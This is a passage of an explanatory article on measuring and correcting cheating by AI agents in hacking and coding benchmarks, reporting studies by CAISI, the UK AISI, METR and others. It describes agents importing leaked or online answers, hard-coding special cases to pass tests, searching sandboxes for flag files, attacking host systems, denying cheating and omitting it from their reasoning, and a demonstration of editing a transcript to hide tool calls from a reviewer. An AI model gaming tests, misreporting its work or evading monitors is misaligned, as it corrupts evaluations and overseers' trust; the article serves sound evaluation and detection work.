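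A search of the transcripts for web addresses would not have found the use of the solution string that someone had left in a Cybench configuration file, because the agents only had to open a local file. The reviewers also had to distinguish runs in which an agent viewed leaked material from runs in which it found the answer there. Claude Opus 4 viewed later commits in some projects' histories through the leak that affected SWE-bench, but CAISI found no run in which it had read the fix for its own task.

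### Why the rates range from 0.3% to 37%

In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues published an audit of several agent benchmarks, known as the DebugML audit after their research group. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) by searching for public write-ups or overwriting tests.

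The DebugML audit's rate of 3.4% is about eleven times CAISI's 0.3%, but the audit divided by successful runs only, while CAISI divided by all runs. If CAISI's agents had passed 20% of their Cybench runs, its rate would be 1.5% of successful runs. The different denominators would explain the whole gap only if the agents had passed about 9% of their runs (0.3 / 3.4). That seems low for a group that included GPT-5 and o3, so differences in the models, their internet access or the detection method probably explain some of the gap.

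Kouremetis and colleagues reported a much higher rate in July 2026. They gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks and tools for searching and reading the web. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes involved it.

| Audit of Cybench | What it counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successes that resulted from contamination | All runs | 0.3% |
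| DebugML | Successes that involved cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successes with any sign of cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | The same successes | All runs | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | All attempts to cheat, successful or not | All runs | 33.0% |

Even with CAISI's denominator, the newer rate is about fifty times higher. The agents came with search tools and had no rule against looking up solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues also judged searches by intent, so a query that named the original competition counted even if the agent never opened a write-up. A pass with one fruitless search could therefore count as cheated, while CAISI counted a success as cheated only if cheating had produced it.

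The agents could evidently have solved many of these tasks without cheating. When the instructions told them not to search for the solution, the share of passes that involved cheating fell to 14.7%, but the overall pass rate hardly changed (41.5% before, 42.2% after). The 37.1% figure is therefore good evidence of how often agents looked for shortcuts, but it overstates how many passes depended on them.

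### How many flags are right

When imports are rare, most of an accurate reviewer's flags can still be wrong. Suppose 10,000 transcripts contain 30 imports, the same rate as CAISI's 0.3%. A reviewer catches 90% of the imports and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts:

- correct flags = 0.90 × 30 = 27
- false flags = 0.01 × 9,970 ≈ 100
- share of flags that are correct = 27 / 127 ≈ 21%

These numbers are invented, but the same reviewer would look much better if imports were more common:

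| Imports in 10,000 transcripts | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 100 | 21% |
| 300 | 270 | 97 | 74% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 85 | 94% |

A tester who reported the raw flags in the first row would put the import rate at 1.27%, more than four times the actual rate. Checking the 127 flagged transcripts by hand corrects this. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 42 hours, compared with over 3,300 hours for all 10,000 transcripts.

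Using several reviewers also helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors at the rates above, requiring two of three reviewers to agree would leave about three false flags and catch 29 of the 30 imports. In practice, a confusing transcript is likely to mislead all three, particularly if they share a flawed rubric.

Missed imports are harder to count. In the first example, three remain among 9,873 unflagged transcripts, and a random sample of 300 would have only about a 9% chance of including any. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, still recommends sampling unflagged transcripts. For rare behaviour, it also suggests starting with a broader search or adding artificial cases. Artificial cases give a clear count of misses,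 but they may be easier to spot than the methods agents use.

The best way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to use tasks where the right label is certain. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models impossible coding tasks, whose visible tests contradicted the specification, so every pass was a cheat. A language model reviewed the runs and caught all 55 cheats, but it also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes on ordinary versions of the tasks. In three of those five, the agent had written its code to fit a faulty test, and in the other two it had tried to install a package without network access.

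But all 55 cheats were grader gaming, in which the agent wrote a special case into its code to satisfy the test, and no run lasted longer than 30 turns. Imports in long transcripts are harder to find. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their reviewing model missed more events, such as a search for flag files at step 200, in transcripts of over 100 messages. They added a program that looked for suspicious words and commands, sent any disagreements between the program and the model back to the model, and had a person settle the rest.

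### The UK study of attempted cheating

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its own hacking tests. The study defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended route, using an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. This covers imports, such as solutions from the internet, and attacks on the machine that hosts the run. AISI used a language model as a monitor to label whole runs and individual actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had already found. AISI treats the results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

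The rates of attempted cheating were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, which gives each rate a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three GPT models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its cheating, and thinks the details of training matter more.

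These rates include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised any score. AISI also manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results. It believes undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but acknowledges that this depends on what its reviewers can detect.

When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often described a prohibited action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. By contrast, when Ghosh asked models for a final report on their work, they disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. They may have been more open because their instructions had not forbidden it. When not asked for a report, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats. Asking is worthwhile because it can reveal cheating, but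 a denial is weak evidence that a run was honest.

The models' written reasoning was also incomplete. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote none for the cheating action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases, although the tool calls were still in the transcript. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

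### What a transcript leaves out

Tool calls also show only part of what an agent did. If an agent on the date task writes a program that downloads the corrected function, pastes it into the library and prints "done", the transcript contains the program and the word "done", but not the function itself. A reviewer has to read the code closely to see what it fetched. If the agent had found the program ready-made, the transcript might not contain the code either.

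An agent may also alter the record, as METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh hid two tool calls from a simple keyword-based reviewer by rewriting a transcript that the agent could edit. A signed log outside the sandbox still contained both calls. In a separate pilot of 40 runs, the model never altered its transcript, so the demonstration is evidence that tampering is possible but not that it is common.

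Links between runs are even harder to see, because each transcript may look ordinary. One agent on the date task might save a file called notes.txt to a shared package store, and another might later download it while installing its tools. A reviewer who reads only the second agent's transcript sees a download from a permitted server. The first agent's transcript shows an upload, which may have a harmless purpose.

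*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem in teams of agents. A coordinator can split a harmful job into requests so small that no other agent's transcript shows the whole job. The paper recommends watching the coordinator's transcript because it contains every request. Runs that are meant to be separate have no official coordinator, so the nearest equivalent is the log of any service they share. A tester can also group transcripts by task and time and review them together, which at least makes repeated file names, web addresses and phrases visible.

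### Other records that help

Different records catch different imports, and the most useful ones are those that the agent cannot change.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | Contact with an unexpected destination, or a download that the transcript does not show | An answer from a permitted destination |
| Log of a shared service | A file that one run wrote and another read | The identity of each run, if they all use one credential |
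| Planted marker strings | Access to files that no honest run needs | An agent that reads a marker without repeating it |
| Times and step counts | An answer that came too quickly for the agent to have worked it out | An import late in a long run |

Network records are useful as a first alert. In Ghosh's experiment, fixed rules applied to records outside the sandbox caught only 27 of the 55 cheats, but the five honest runs they flagged had all tried to use the network, as the operating system's own counters confirmed. Network monitoring also gave UK AISI its first sign of the July 2026 attacks, and staff read the transcripts afterwards. In another of the institute's hacking tests, a security alert revealed that an agent with an accidentally impossible task had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. Staff need to check such records promptly, as OpenAI's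 late discovery of the Hugging Face attack shows.

The designer of a shared service should log reads as well as writes, because a log of writes alone would not show agents that copied an answer without posting anything. The designer should also give each run its own credential, unlike the shared one that OpenAI's agents used.

A marker string is a random value that the designer plants where an honest agent has no reason to look, such as beside the hidden tests. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends distrusting the score of any run that reproduces one. The markers in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) look like passwords in ordinary settings files. Each ends in six random characters, with about 2.2 billion possible combinations, so it can be traced to a single task. That benchmark checks whether an agent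 leaks secrets, so the agent's reason for reading the file does not matter. A designer looking for imported answers has to place markers more carefully, because an honest agent may well print a settings file while looking for a bug.

Giving each run its own marker could also expose channels between runs. If one run's marker turned up in another run's transcript, something must have passed between them. But an agent that shares only a number, as many did on the German wiki, would not pass on the marker.

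Speed is the weakest of these signals. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps. In an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts of hacking tasks, AISI checked for runs with fewer than two messages from the model, which would have suggested a lucky guess or broken scoring, and found none. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and the shorter ones tended to be successes, so a short run is not suspicious in itself. Comparing a run with others on the same task is more useful. The wiki agent that answered the Nevada question instantly would stand out because others had needed time to find the figure. Imports can also come late in a run. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, when no rule forbade cheating, the typical cheating agent first cheated 42% of the way through its session.

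### Written rules

A reviewer can identify violations more reliably if the instructions specify what is allowed. CAISI found that its own instructions often did not. It had not told agents that looking up Cybench flags or walkthroughs was forbidden. On CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit a known software flaw, it had banned all additional information about the flaw, although it considered it reasonable to download and study the program's source code.

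The new CVE-Bench rules allow agents to inspect the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. Under these rules, reaching the required result without using the flaw counts as a failure. CAISI puts the rules in labelled blocks, separate from hints, and found that the clearer instructions reduced false alarms from its reviewers.

Explicit rules also reduce cheating. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, agents attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs without a rule, 18.6% with a plain rule, and 8.5% with a detailed list of prohibited actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Ghosh found that one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 impossible tasks to one, without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks.

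Rules cannot replace a closed environment, however. Even under the strictest instructions, eight of the 22 models passed at least one task by cheating. Web cheating fell from 161 cases to 25, but cases in which agents searched their own sandboxes for flags or scoring files rose from 15 to 20. CAISI therefore now also runs coding tests fully offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to package installation and a list of approved sites.

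CAISI wants benchmark designers to publish these conditions with the tasks. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts those testers had posted.

### Excluding or rescoring affected runs

Once a tester confirms an import, the original score is no longer valid. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs if violations are rare, or, if they are common, adding a model to the scoring system that reviews runs and automatically marks the affected ones as failures.

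The choice can make a large difference. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and 20 of those passes used an imported answer:

- original score = 60 / 100 = 60%
- affected runs excluded = 40 / 80 = 50%
- affected runs scored as failures = 40 / 100 = 40%

Evaluators who exclude the runs assume the agent would have passed them honestly about as often as it passed the rest, while those who score them as failures assume it would have passed none. Exclusion inflates the agent's score if it imports answers mostly on hard tasks, because the remaining test is easier. Scoring the runs as failures understates the agent's ability if it could have worked out the answers itself.

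In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's score ranges from 35% to 100% depending on how cheating is scored. It passed 19 of 23 tasks, or 83%, but cheated on 11 of those 19. Scoring the 11 as failures gives 8 of 23, or 35%, while excluding them gives 8 of 12, or 67%. It also cheated on four tasks that it failed. Excluding those as well leaves eight tasks, all of which it passed.

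The same model passed 20 of the 23 tasks under a plain rule against cheating and 14 under the strictest rule, and the researchers found no cheating in any of these passes. Chance could shift a result by about four tasks, but both figures are far above the eight clean passes in the original runs. Rerunning the affected tasks under enforced rules, preferably in a closed environment, is therefore better than either correction if the tester has the resources.

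Rescoring had an even larger effect on METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

If a tester can't rerun the tasks, publishing both the original score and the score counting only clean passes shows readers how much the correction changes the result. Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four developers in their study that test hacking ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had excluded cheated runs from its software engineering scores for Claude Opus 4.7 but did not report the same check for the model's hacking tests.
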